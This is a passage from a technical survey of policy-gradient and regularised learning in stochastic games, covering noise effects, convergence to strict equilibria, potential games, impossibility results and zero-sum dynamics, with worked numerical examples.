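This is a weak form of instability. One noisy step can carry players out of a neighbourhood smaller than the step, but they may not go far and may come back. Robin Pemantle (1990) proved a stronger result for fully mixed equilibria at which some displacements grow. If the steps shrink like 1/n and the noise can push in every direction, the learning process converges to such an equilibrium with probability zero.

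### Noise that drives players to the extremes

In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025) obtain a much stronger result with a different noise model. Players learn in continuous time, and each player's totals grow at the rate of the true payoffs plus Brownian noise. The strength of the noise may depend on the current strategies, and the noise may be correlated across actions and players, as when a traffic jam delays several routes at once. The main requirement is that the noise never vanishes in any direction.

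Under this model, in every game and at every noise level, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. It may leave again, but it will return close to some pure strategy infinitely often. This happens because noise accumulates. If a player has two equally good actions, the difference between their totals is only accumulated noise, whose standard deviation grows like the square root of time. If the standard deviation is 1 after one unit of time, it is 10 after a hundred. By then, the totals differ by at least 5 with probability about 62 per cent, and a difference of 5 is enough for exponential weights to give one action more than 99 per cent of the probability.

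Cauvin and colleagues then prove that only pure Nash equilibria can be limits of the process, so in a game without one, the process never converges. In an entry deterrence game that they simulate, around half of the starting points lead to mixed outcomes without noise, but any noise makes convergence to these outcomes impossible. This sharpens a result by Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), who showed in *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* that strict equilibria remain attracting under payoff noise of any size, and that any state which attracts players with positive probability is a Nash equilibrium. They had not excluded mixed equilibria.

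When there is no pure equilibrium, the players may still narrow down their choices. Suppose each player has a set of actions such that, whenever everyone plays within these sets, any player who switches to an action outside its set earns less. Cauvin and colleagues call such a collection of sets closed under better replies, and prove that these are exactly the collections that attract the players. A strict equilibrium is the smallest case, with one action per player. The totals of the outside actions fall behind at a steady rate, while the noise in them grows only slightly faster than the square root of time, so it cannot reverse the trend for long.

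Three limits matter for anyone who wants to apply this to policy gradients in stochastic games:

- The noise never fades. In a discrete algorithm this corresponds to a constant step size. When steps shrink fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite, the accumulated noise has a finite variance, and the pressure towards the extremes that moved the indifferent player above runs out.
- The theorems require a penalty whose slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Exponential weights qualifies, while lazy projection does not.
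- Finite time can be very long. The bound on the expected time to get within ε of a pure strategy is exponential in a quantity that, for exponential weights, grows like 1/ε².

Which strategies are stable also depends on the source of the noise. In one biological model, random shocks affect the growth rates of competing types, and the stable pure strategies depend on the strength of the shocks to each type. In another model, players imitate one another, and with enough noise every pure strategy profile becomes stable, even if it is not an equilibrium. The result that only equilibria survive holds when players instead add up noisy payoffs.

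### Arriving exactly, with exact gradients

At a strict equilibrium, learners can do more than approach. Zhang, Ren and Li, in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, prove that projected gradient ascent with exact gradients reaches a strict equilibrium after finitely many updates if it starts close enough. They measure the distance D between two profiles by adding up the absolute differences between action probabilities for each player in each state and taking the largest sum. Let Δ be the smallest gradient gap at the equilibrium, which is the smallest value, over players and states, of expected visits times the loss from the best alternative action. If the starting distance is at most

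Δ(1 − γ)³ / (8 · N · S · ΣA_i),

where γ is here the discount factor, N the number of players, S the number of states and ΣA_i the total number of actions over all players, then each update with step size η lowers D by at least ηΔ/2, until it reaches zero.

The distance to the equilibrium falls by a fixed amount with each update because, by continuity, the gradient gap throughout the region is at least half as large as at the equilibrium. The projection caps at 1 any probability that a step would carry past 1, so no step size is too large, and a large enough one takes the players to the equilibrium in a single update.

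The region is very small, however. At always-C in the two-state game, Δ is 0.23 and the discount factor is 0.8, so the radius is 0.23 × 0.008/128, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The region therefore includes only policies in which each player's probability of C is within about 0.000007 of 1. But with a step size of 0.1, players who start with probability 0.95 of C in both states reach always-C exactly on the fourth update. Players who start at 0.75, about 35,000 times the certified radius away, also get to always-C if the steps are small.

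Zhang, Ren and Li also used simulations to measure the region of attraction in their prisoner's dilemma with a noisy record of past cooperation. The target was the equilibrium in which players cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. Players started by defecting after defection and cooperating after cooperation with a random probability between 0.6 and 1. The share of runs that reached the target was 48 per cent when the record was wrong 10 per cent of the time, 66 per cent with a 5 per cent error rate, and 77 per cent with a 1 per cent error rate. A more accurate record increases the loss from defecting, and the gradient gap after cooperation rose from 433 to 2,499 as the error rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent. The theorem predicts the direction of the effect, since its radius is proportional to the smallest gap, but a gap almost six times as large increased the share of successful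 runs by only 60 per cent.

### Arriving exactly, with noisy gradients

When the gradients are noisy, this argument fails for ordinary projection, which discards the evidence from earlier steps, so one bad estimate can always move a player away from the equilibrium. Lazy projection keeps that evidence in running totals. A lead of 1 in these totals makes the policy deterministic, and any lead beyond that protects it against bad estimates. With a lead of 3 and a step size of 0.01, a single estimate would have to be wrong by more than 200 to make the policy mixed again.

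Giannou and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, learners using lazy projection reach a strict equilibrium exactly, after finitely many episodes, and stay there. The schedules must satisfy the two conditions of the local convergence theorem, the equilibrium actions must start with a large enough lead, and γ must be small enough for the chosen δ.

The proof adds up the changes in the lead over the episodes. While the policies stay near the equilibrium, the true gradient gap is at least some constant c, so over n episodes the true gradient adds at least c times the sum of the step sizes to the lead. The two conditions keep the accumulated noise and bias below a fixed limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and a large enough starting lead offsets them. The lead therefore never falls low enough for the policies to leave the region, and since the step sizes have an infinite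 sum, it eventually passes 1 in every state.

The same calculation gives the arrival time. The steps γ/k^p add up to roughly γ·n^(1−p)/(1−p) after n episodes, and c times this sum has to cover the missing lead. Solving for n gives a power of 1/(1 − p). The bound that Giannou and colleagues state is of order

(M·S·A/(cγ))^(1/(1−p)),

where M measures how far the players start from the equilibrium, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit. At p = 1 the steps add up only to about γ log n, so the arrival time is exponential in 1/(cγ).

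At always-D in the two-state game, the gap in G is 0.10. The table gives the number of episodes the true gradient alone would take to add a lead of 1 there if the gap stayed constant and m = 0.

| Step exponent p | γ = 1 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 11,000 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 92,000 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 4 million |
| 0.9 | 770 | 25 billion |
| 1 | 12,400 | about 10⁴³ |

The right-hand column is more realistic, because the theorem needs a small γ to control the noise. For ordinary projection with unbiased gradients, p = 1 gave the best guaranteed rate, but here it is the worst choice by a wide margin. Players who learn from rewards alone need p above 2/3 under this theorem, so about 0.7 is sensible for them. Bravo and Mertikopoulos find a similar contrast in continuous time. A large, constant learning parameter speeds up convergence to strict equilibria even under noise, whereas players who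 want to minimise their regret in a changing environment should let it decay like one over the square root of time.

The reserve that keeps a lazy learner at an equilibrium also keeps it at a wrong action. If early noise gives the wrong action a lead of 5, the true gradient has to wear that lead down before the policy changes at all, and because the steps shrink over time, this takes longer the later it starts. A lazy learner also reacts late when another player changes its policy.

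With reward-only feedback, players keep exploring even after the policy π_n has reached the equilibrium exactly, so their actions still sometimes deviate from it. If the exploration rate is 1/n^(1/3), it is still 1 per cent after a million episodes, and players at always-C then each earn about 3.11 per episode instead of 3.15. Deviations become rarer but never stop, because the exploration rates have an infinite sum.

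Players could avoid this problem by turning off exploration once they reach an equilibrium, but they can't reliably tell when they have reached one. A player can see that its own policy has become deterministic, but this also happens when noise has pushed it to the wrong action. In that case, it needs exploration to discover the error.

### What no method can do in every game

All of these guarantees are local and apply only to strict equilibria. A stronger result for all games is not attainable, and this has little to do with noise. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no uncoupled learning dynamics lead to Nash equilibrium in every game. Giannou and colleagues call dynamics uncoupled if a player's update rule does not depend explicitly on the other players' payoffs.

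Gradient learning is uncoupled under all three kinds of feedback, because even an exact gradient depends only on the player's own rewards, the transitions and the other players' policies, not on the other players' rewards. The theorem is about one-shot games, but a one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state that always stops after the first step, so a method that worked in every stochastic game would also work in every one-shot game.

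The 2003 theorem covers deterministic rules that react only to current play, and a 2006 follow-up paper showed that its conclusion can fail for rules that use randomness and memory. If a game has a pure equilibrium, players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find one without knowing each other's payoffs. However, these procedures search through the possible profiles instead of following gradients.

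A later result removes the restriction to uncoupled rules. In 2023 Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved that in some games, every continuous rule mapping the current strategies to the next ones fails to reach the Nash equilibria from some starting points. The games in their proof are degenerate, and a small change in payoffs could remove the obstacle. But for approximate equilibria with a small enough tolerance, they proved the same failure for a non-negligible set of games.

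Stochastic games add a computational difficulty. Giannou and colleagues point to strong lower bounds on the computation needed to find even a coarse correlated equilibrium when players take turns and their policies depend only on the current state. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random device may coordinate the players' actions, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. This requirement is much weaker than that of a Nash equilibrium, and the difficulty remains even for a central planner who knows the whole game.

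Learners' frequencies of play can still converge to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Giannou and colleagues cite V-learning, an algorithm by Chi Jin and colleagues that achieves this at a rate of 1/√n in general stochastic games. But players may still play poorly in such an equilibrium. Yannick Viossat and Andriy Zapechelnyuk showed that even in simple symmetric two-player games, a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

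## Potential games and other games with global guarantees

No method reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, but in some classes of games gradient learning can reach one from any starting point. In potential games, each player's gradient is the gradient of one common function with respect to that player's own policy. In games with a global stability condition, the gradients never point away from one particular equilibrium, whatever policies the players use.

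### One function for all players

A Markov potential game has a function Φ of the joint policy that records every player's gain from changing its own policy:

V_i(π'_i, π_−i) − V_i(π) = Φ(π'_i, π_−i) − Φ(π)

for every player i, every profile π and every alternative policy π'_i. Zhang, Ren and Li, in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, also require Φ to be the expected total of some per-step function of the state and the joint action, and the equality to hold from every starting state.

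The simplest case is a team game, in which all players receive the same reward, so Φ is their common value. The two-state game becomes a team game if each player receives the average of the two players' rewards. When only one player defects, both then receive 0.5 in G and 0.05 in B.

Differentiating the equation with respect to player i's action probabilities shows that v_i(π) is player i's part of the gradient of Φ. So when each player follows their own gradient, together they do projected gradient ascent on Φ. With small enough steps, Φ never falls, so the players cannot cycle.

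In the original two-state game, exact gradient play from the coin-tossing profile ended at always-D, worth 0.55 per episode. In the team version, the gradient at the same profile favours C by 0.63 in G and by 0.42 in B. It keeps favouring C in both states until the players reach always-C, worth 3.15.

Gradient ascent can also converge to a local maximum of Φ that is not global. If both players start by always defecting in B, neither gains by cooperating there alone, because only mutual cooperation leads back to G. They learn to cooperate in G and end at a profile worth 2.0. Zhang, Ren and Li prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of Φ, and that fully mixed equilibria are saddle points unless Φ is constant. Some deterministic profile always maximises Φ, so a Markov potential game has at least one deterministic equilibrium. In a small coordination game, Zhang,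 Ren and Li found 13 strict equilibria with different rewards, and which one the players reached depended on their starting policies.

### Which games have a potential

A potential is hard to find once actions influence the state. Zhang, Ren and Li adapt a test that Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley devised for one-shot games in 1996. Suppose a game has a potential Φ, and the players change policies one at a time until they return to their original policies. Φ then returns to its starting value, so the players' gains from their own changes must add up to zero.

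The original two-state game fails this test. Player 1 starts with always-D, and player 2 starts with the "conditional" policy, which plays C in G and D in B.

| Move | Mover's value before | Mover's value after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to the conditional policy | 0.95 | 2.00 | +1.05 |
| Player 2 switches to always-C | 2.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Player 1 switches back to always-D | 2.00 | 0.95 | −1.05 |
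| Player 2 switches back to the conditional policy | 0 | 0.45 | +0.45 |

The gains add up to 0.20 rather than zero, so no potential exists. Each state is a potential game when played once on its own, so the failure comes from the transitions between states. Zhang, Ren and Li's prisoner's dilemma, which keeps a record of past cooperation, is not a potential game for the same reason.

Besides team games, two kinds of stochastic game are always Markov potential games. In the first, each state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the next state. In the second, each player has a local state that only it controls, and it chooses its actions based only on that state. Its reward is a function common to all players plus a term that depends only on the other players.

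Wireless transmission is an example of the second kind. Each user picks a transmission power, which drains its battery and interferes with the other users. Its data rate is log(1 + x_i/(1 + X_−i)), where x_i is the strength of its own signal and X_−i is the total strength of the others'. This equals log(1 + X) − log(1 + X_−i), where X is the total strength of all signals, and user i does not affect the second term. If two users of signal strength 1 start transmitting one after the other, the first gains a rate of 0.69 and the second gains 0.41, and the common function log(1 + X) rises by the same amounts.

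Etesami reports that several groups now study Markov α-potential games, which relax the definition by letting the change in Φ differ from the deviating player's gain by up to α. The loop above has four moves and a total gain of 0.20, so α is at least 0.05 for the two-state game.

### Exact gradients

Zhang, Ren and Li use a five-step proof to bound the number of updates that exact gradient play needs. Here ζ is the chance of stopping, which equals one minus the discount factor, and ε is the target Nash gap, not an exploration rate.

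1. The gradient of Φ changes by at most β = 2ΣA_i/ζ³ per unit of distance, where ΣA_i is the number of actions added up over all players.
2. With step size 1/β, an update that moves the policies by a distance d raises Φ by at least βd²/2.
3. Φ cannot rise by more than its range R in total. Over T updates, the squared distances therefore add up to at most 2R/β.
4. A short move means that the gradient predicts little gain for anyone. By gradient dominance, the Nash gap after the update is then at most 4C√S·βd, where C is the mismatch coefficient and S the number of states.
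5. The average squared Nash gap over T updates is therefore at most 32C²SβR/T.

An average squared gap of at most ε² requires T of order 1/ε². In the team version of the two-state game, β is 1,000, C is 9 and R is at most 3.15, so the bound for ε = 0.1 is 1.6 billion updates. But with the same step size of 0.001, players who start by choosing each action with equal probability need about 2,400 updates to reach always-C.

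The bound grows with the sum of the players' action counts, whereas the bound for a central planner who treats the team as one learner grows with their product. Ten players with five actions each have 50 actions in total but almost ten million joint actions. However, the planner is sure to find the best joint policy, while the independent players may stop at an equilibrium like the one worth 2.0.

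### Where the extra powers of ε come from

With estimated gradients, an update can lower Φ. Zhang, Ren and Li show that the loss is at most half the step size times the squared error of the gradient estimate. The average squared Nash gap is then bounded, up to constants, by

1/T + (bias)² + variance + (exploration rate)².

The last term arises because a player who must give every action a minimum probability cannot play its best reply exactly. All four terms have to be of order ε², and each has its own cost:

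- The first term again requires order 1/ε² updates.
- To bring the variance down to ε², the players need order 1/ε² observations for each gradient.
- The exploration rate has to be of order ε, so the players try some actions on only a fraction ε of their visits to a state. This multiplies the data they need by at least 1/ε.
- The bias from cutting endless play short shrinks so quickly with the length of the run that the horizon adds only a logarithm.

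These factors multiply to 1/ε⁵. Zhang, Ren and Li get 1/ε⁶ because their proof has a factor of 1/ε² for exploration. The proof uses a concentration inequality that accounts for how large an observation can be but not for how rarely a player makes it.

| Feedback | Factor from exploration | Total data | Cost of a tenfold smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | None | 1/ε² updates | 100 times |
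| Simulator | None | 1/ε⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Own play, sharper count | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times |
| Own play, Zhang, Ren and Li | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million times |

Barakat and colleagues prove the rates in the second and third rows for a class that includes Markov potential games. They use a simulator that can start play from any state with any action, so the players do not have to wait to try a rare action by chance. Before Zhang, Ren and Li, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues had reached 1/ε⁶ using REINFORCE estimates and a fixed exploration rate. Dongsheng Ding and colleagues obtained 1/ε⁵ in 2022 with a method that also handles very large state spaces.

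The other factors matter as much in practice. Zhang, Ren and Li summarise their total as order N/ε⁶ for N players. But their number of updates is proportional to ΣA_i, so if every player has the same number of actions, multiplying the two requirements gives order N²/ε⁶. The total also contains a factor of (1/ζ)¹¹, which is about 49 million for a discount factor of 0.8.

The two-state game fails their theorem's requirement that every state be reachable under any policies, because play never leaves B when the players always choose D. A player in this game would have to collect its data over many episodes, each with a fresh start.

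In the paper's test, the method needed far less play than the theory suggests. Two agents moved around a three-by-three grid and earned a reward only when they stood together in one of two opposite corners. The agents made 300 updates, each based on 10,000 steps of play, with an exploration rate of 0.1. The Nash gap fell close to zero and then stayed slightly above it because of the exploration.

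### Does it matter that the estimates are biased?

Zhang, Ren and Li's objection to the unbiased estimates of Leonardos and colleagues has little effect on the rate. The error budget above allows any bias of order ε, and Barakat and colleagues use truncated, and therefore biased, episodes, which adds a logarithmic factor. In games that stop at random, agents can also avoid the bias by keeping their updated policies in the set where every action has a minimum probability.

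### Best, average and last iterates

All these counts concern the average of the Nash gaps over the run. If the average squared gap is at most ε², at least one policy in the run has a gap of at most ε, and a policy drawn at random from the run has a gap of at most about 1.7ε with probability at least two thirds. The players cannot directly pick out the best policy because they don't observe the Nash gap.

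The bounds do not cover the average of the policies. Suppose two players want to meet, and both go to A in one profile and to B in another. If they average the two profiles, each player independently chooses A or B with equal probability, so they miss each other half the time.

The bounds do not guarantee a small Nash gap for the last policy either. Each update raises Φ by an amount proportional to the squared Nash gap, so large gaps can occur only a limited number of times, but this does not determine when they occur. The players may pass close to a saddle point, where the gap is almost zero and progress is slow, and the gap then grows again as they move away. In Zhang, Ren and Li's simulations, the total reward rose steadily while the Nash gap fluctuated as it approached zero.

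A single learner doesn't have this problem. Its gradient dominance inequality compares the current policy with the best policy overall, so a small gradient means that the value is near its maximum. With exact gradients the value never falls, so it stays there. In a game, the inequality compares a player only with its own best reply to the others, so the gradient can be small even when other joint policies have a much higher value. Barakat and colleagues note that this is why the faster last-iterate rates for single learners do not carry over immediately. With exact gradients, the Nash gap of the last policy still goes to zero in a Markov potential game, but the theorem gives no rate. Once the players are near a strict equilibrium, the local last-iterate results apply.

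### Utilities that are not sums of rewards

Some goals cannot be expressed as a reward for each step. For example, a patrol team may want to divide its time between places in fixed proportions, so the value of a visit depends on how often the team has been there. In the general-utility Markov games of Barakat and colleagues, each player's utility is a function F_i of visit frequencies, which measure how often each player is in each state and takes each action, with later steps discounted. F_i must be jointly concave in all players' frequencies.

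The players can still use policy gradients, because the derivative of F_i with respect to a frequency acts as a reward. For example, a player that wants to spread its time evenly can maximise the entropy of its visits. If it spends 80 per cent of its time in G and 20 per cent in B, the reward is higher in B than in G by ln 4, or about 1.39. The difference shrinks as the player shifts towards B and is zero at an even split.

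In each update, the players therefore estimate the visit frequencies, compute the derivative rewards, and then estimate the gradient for those rewards. Errors in the frequency estimates carry over into the rewards, which adds a source of bias that ordinary games lack. If a player's utility depends on the others' frequencies, the others also have to broadcast their estimates.

When a common potential exists, the rates in the table above apply. The need for a potential is again the main restriction, but joint concavity also excludes some simple goals, such as a utility equal to the product of two players' frequencies. The learning theorems assume that the derivatives of F_i are bounded. The entropy of state–action frequencies violates this assumption because its derivative goes to infinity as a frequency goes to zero. For the theorems to apply, a player with this goal would need to give every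 action a minimum probability or use a smoothed version of the entropy.

### One equilibrium that the gradients never point away from

Chen and Li (2022), in *Decentralized Policy Gradient for Nash Equilibria Learning of General-sum Stochastic Games*, do without a potential. They assume instead that some profile π⋆ satisfies

⟨v(π), π − π⋆⟩ ≤ 0 for every profile π.

This is the Minty variational inequality. It resembles the definition of a stable equilibrium, but it must hold over the whole policy set and it allows equality. Where equality holds, the gradient may be perpendicular to the direction of π⋆, so plain gradient steps can circle the equilibrium forever.

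Chen and Li deal with this using two nested loops. Each player adds a pull towards an anchor policy to its own gradient. If the strength of the pull exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the gradients, the modified game is strongly monotone and has a single equilibrium. In the inner loop, the players approach that equilibrium with a form of the extra-gradient method that computes only one new gradient per step. In the outer loop, they update the anchor and repeat the inner loop. The pull on a player depends only on that player's own policy, so the players need not communicate.

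With exact gradients, a weighted average of the Nash gaps goes to zero, with weight √k on the k-th policy, so the second half of a long run gets about 65 per cent of the weight. With estimated gradients, the weights are k^(1/4), the second half gets about 58 per cent, and the average goes to zero in probability. Both results are asymptotic and, like the bounds for potential games, do not cover the last policy. Each agent estimates its gradient by averaging over several truncated episodes, crediting each action only with the rewards that follow it.

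Chen and Li also allow continuous states and actions, but they require a policy's probabilities to be concave in its parameters. A Gaussian policy meets their conditions only if every possible action lies within one standard deviation of every possible mean.

The Minty inequality rules out far more games than that. Suppose π⋆ satisfies it and the game has a different strict equilibrium π°. At π°, any move towards another profile lowers payoffs to first order, so ⟨v(π°), π° − π⋆⟩ is positive, which contradicts the inequality. So no game with two strict equilibria can satisfy the inequality. The two-state game has three, and its team version has at least two. This method therefore does not apply to most coordination problems, the standard examples of potential games.

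### Players who control separate states

Etesami assumes that each player has its own local state, and that the next local state depends only on that player's current state and action. Rewards may depend on everyone's states and actions. For example, if a household has solar panels and a battery, its own consumption and the weather determine how full the battery is, while the price it pays for extra electricity depends on total demand. The two-state game does not satisfy this assumption, since both players together determine the next state.

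Each player observes only its own state, actions and rewards, and does not know how its actions affect its state. It updates its policy after every step, without episodes or signals from the other players. It chooses long-run frequencies of state–action pairs instead of action probabilities, because its average reward is linear in these frequencies when the other players' frequencies are fixed.

Learning without episodes creates a new bias, because the latest reward comes from states that still reflect older policies. The proof handles this by using a recent window of order log T steps, where T is now the number of steps. The window is short enough that the policies barely change within it, yet long enough for each local state to become nearly independent of its value at the start of the window.

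For arbitrary rewards, each player's average regret against any fixed policy shrinks like 1/√T over a run of length T, so the empirical distribution of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The constants depend on the sizes of the local state spaces, not the size of the joint state space.

The equilibrium is only approximate because, to ensure exploration, the method makes each player spend at least a fixed share δ of its time on every state–action pair. Lowering δ brings the outcome closer to a true equilibrium, but the leading constant in the bound grows like 1/δ³. The bound also applies only after a very long run, about ten billion steps with two local states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and an expected two steps to visit both states.

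To prove convergence to a Nash policy, Etesami also assumes a strict version of the Minty inequality, in which equality holds only at the equilibrium. With suitably shrinking steps, the policies then converge with high probability to the equilibrium of the game with the floor, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game. This last-iterate guarantee holds from any starting point but gives no rate.

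The strict inequality allows only one equilibrium. It also requires each player's best reply there to be unique, which follows from changing only one player's strategy at the equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors therefore does not satisfy it, because every action is equally good at its equilibrium.

The separate states must also mix quickly under every policy. A robot that can stand still violates this condition, because a policy of never moving keeps it where it started. The wireless user whose battery only drains also violates it, although its game has a potential.

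## Zero-sum games, where plain gradient play cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give player 1 the same value, and an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent. Yet gradient learning fails in one of the simplest such games, even when the players know their gradients exactly.

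### Matching pennies with exact gradients

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Let x and y be the amounts by which player 1's and player 2's probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is then 4xy, and player 2's is −4xy. One projected gradient update with step size η gives

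x′ = x + 2ηy, y′ = y − 2ηx.

When both equations are squared and added, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + 4η²)(x² + y²).

Away from the boundary, every update therefore moves the players further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 4 per cent per update. Players who both start with probability 0.6 of heads spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 32 updates, and after 67 updates player 1 plays heads with certainty. The projection then stops the distance from growing, but the players keep circling near the edge of the policy set.

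Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.1/n, which satisfy the conditions of the local convergence theorem, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by about 7 per cent in total. The players then circle at that distance forever, more and more slowly. Zero-mean noise in the gradients increases the expected squared distance further by adding its variance.

The average of the players' policies approaches the equilibrium because deviations on opposite sides of a cycle cancel. But Daskalakis and colleagues point out that this convergence depends on convexity, which stochastic games lack.

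### Two learning speeds

Daskalakis and colleagues make one player learn much more slowly than the other. The fast player comes close to a best reply before the slow one has moved far, so the slow player in effect minimises its worst-case loss. In matching pennies, player 1's worst-case loss is 2|x| per round, which is smallest at the equilibrium.

Suppose player 1 uses a step size of 0.001 and player 2 a step size of 0.1, both with exact gradients. Player 1 ends up within about 0.05 of the equilibrium probability, so no opponent can win more than about 0.1 per round from player 1. Player 2 keeps moving between always playing heads and always playing tails. In general, the slower player's remaining distance from the equilibrium probability is about half the square root of the ratio of the smaller step size to the larger.

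Daskalakis and colleagues prove a theorem for zero-sum stochastic games with reward-only feedback. Both players use REINFORCE with constant exploration rates. For a target accuracy ε, the slow player uses a step size of order ε^10.5 and an exploration rate of order ε, while the fast player uses a step size of order ε⁶ and an exploration rate of order ε². The slow player's expected worst-case loss, averaged over all its policies during the run, is then within ε of the best possible.

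This was the first guarantee with a finite number of episodes for independent policy gradients in such games. Daskalakis and colleagues bound the number of episodes by order 1/ε^12.5, or about 3 trillion for ε = 0.1 with all constants set to one. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ζ^48.5, which is about 10³⁴ if the game stops with probability 0.2 at each step. They did not try to optimise these exponents.

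The players also have to agree beforehand on who learns slowly. To obtain good policies for both, they need a second run with the roles reversed.

### Trial steps and noise

Extra-gradient methods, which update each policy with the gradient found after a trial step, keep the two players symmetric. In matching pennies, the squared distance then changes by the factor

1 − 4η² + 16η⁴,

which is 0.9616 for η = 0.1. The trial step turns 4 per cent growth into a decline of almost 4 per cent. Optimistic methods get a similar effect from one gradient per update, by using the previous gradient to predict the next one.

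The first convergence proofs for these methods assumed exact gradients. In one-shot zero-sum games, the current policies approach equilibrium at a linear rate, so the error shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per update. That percentage depends on the game and can be arbitrarily small.

Noise in the gradient estimates removes most of the benefit of the trial step. Suppose each player estimates both gradients with REINFORCE, using one episode for each. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, the noise adds about 2η² to the expected squared distance from equilibrium in each update, while the trial step removes about 4η² times the current squared distance. The two effects balance at a squared distance of about 0.5, whatever the step size η. The corners of the policy set are also at that squared distance, so the players wander over the whole set.

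Players can avoid this problem by making the update step much smaller than the trial step. With a trial step of 0.1 and an update step of 0.01, the balance point falls to about 0.027. Averaging each gradient over many episodes also works.

Even with exact gradients, the usual convergence proofs for extra-gradient methods don't always apply to stochastic games, because they rely on the Minty inequality. Daskalakis and colleagues show that this inequality can fail in a zero-sum game with one state, two actions per player and a unique equilibrium, if the actions affect the chance of stopping. In their simulations, extra-gradient play still converged, even in a game where the inequality failed arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, though there it converged more slowly and with oscillations. They left a proof of convergence as an open problem.

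### Regularisation

A third remedy changes the game. Each player receives a bonus for keeping its policy spread out, usually τ times the entropy of its action probabilities. The bonus pulls the players towards the uniform policy and gives the new game a single equilibrium that attracts them. In matching pennies, the squared distance near the equilibrium changes by the factor

1 − 4ητ + 4η²(1 + τ²).

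With η = 0.1, a bonus of τ = 0.2 gives 0.9616, the same as the extra-gradient method.

The two methods respond differently to noise, however. Smaller steps help with the bonus, because its pull is proportional to η while the variance from the noise is proportional to η². For τ = 0.2 and REINFORCE estimates, the two balance at about 0.026 when η = 0.01 and 0.0025 when η = 0.001.

Regularisation biases the equilibrium, though not in matching pennies, where the equilibrium is already uniform. Suppose player 1 gets 0 instead of 1 when both coins show tails. In equilibrium, both players then choose heads with probability 1/3. In the regularised equilibrium with τ = 0.1, player 1 chooses heads with probability about 0.36 and player 2 with probability about 0.31. The duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating alone in the unregularised game, is about 0.045. Halving τ roughly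 halves this gap.

In 2021, Shicong Cen and colleagues proved the first finite-time guarantees for entropy regularisation in stochastic games under full information. When players observe only their rewards, they have to balance the bias from regularisation against the noise. For one-shot games, *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) shows that after T rounds the players are within a distance of order 1/(τ√T) of the regularised equilibrium, where τ is the regularisation strength. That equilibrium has a duality gap of order τ in the original game. Choosing τ of order T^(−1/4) balances the two errors, so the total error also shrinks like T^(−1/4).

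### Why the current policy converges more slowly

Players who see only their own rewards can shrink the gap of their average policy at a rate of T^(−1/2). Fiegel and colleagues prove that the guarantees are weaker for the players' current policies if they cannot see each other's actions. In that setting, no method can shrink the root-mean-square gap of the current policies faster than T^(−1/4) in every game, or the expected gap faster than T^(−1/3).

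Their proof uses a pair of two-action games that differ only in a small number e. Player 1 pays player 2 an amount that is 0 or 1, with the following probabilities of paying 1:

| | Player 2 picks the left column | Player 2 picks the right column |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks the top row | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
| Player 1 picks the bottom row | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 1's equilibrium policy depends on the sign of e, which Player 1 does not know. Player 2's equilibrium policy is to choose each column with probability 1/2, whatever e is.

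1. If player 2 picks left with probability 1/2 + δ, player 1's average loss in the top row is 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δe. The bottom row's average loss does not depend on e.
2. Player 1 therefore learns about e only through the term 2δe. When player 2 is exactly at equilibrium, δ is zero and player 1 learns nothing.
3. Telling the two games apart requires the sum of (δe)² over all rounds to reach some constant.
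4. If player 2 stays far from equilibrium, this takes about 1/e² rounds, which gives the familiar T^(−1/2) rate.
5. If player 2 approaches equilibrium at the rate t^(−1/4), the sum of δ² over T rounds grows only like √T. Player 1 can then detect an e of order T^(−1/4), but nothing smaller. A faster approach by player 2 would slow player 1 down even more.

For example, if e is either 0.05 or −0.05, player 1's average loss in the top row differs by 0.1 between the two games when the opponent always picks left. Against an opponent with δ = 0.02, it differs by only 0.004, so player 1 needs about 600 times as much data to tell the games apart.

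The obstacle disappears if player 1 can see which column player 2 chose, because the loss from the top row against the left column differs by 2|e| between the two games, however close player 2 is to equilibrium. With this feedback, Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, reaches a duality gap of order √(d/t), where d is the number of actions per player. Up to logarithmic factors, this is the best possible rate in both d and t.

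### Reaching the limit from rewards alone

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yang Cai and colleagues, 2023) gave the first convergence rates for current policies under reward-only feedback. In one-shot games, the duality gap of these policies shrinks like t^(−1/8) with high probability. The table compares the rates for these games, again with all constants set to one.

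| Feedback | Policy measured | Gap after t rounds | Rounds to reach a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Average | t^(−1/2) | 100 |
| Own reward and opponent's action | Current | t^(−1/2) | 100 |
| Own reward, best method now | Current | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| Own reward, first method in 2023 | Current | t^(−1/8) | 100 million |
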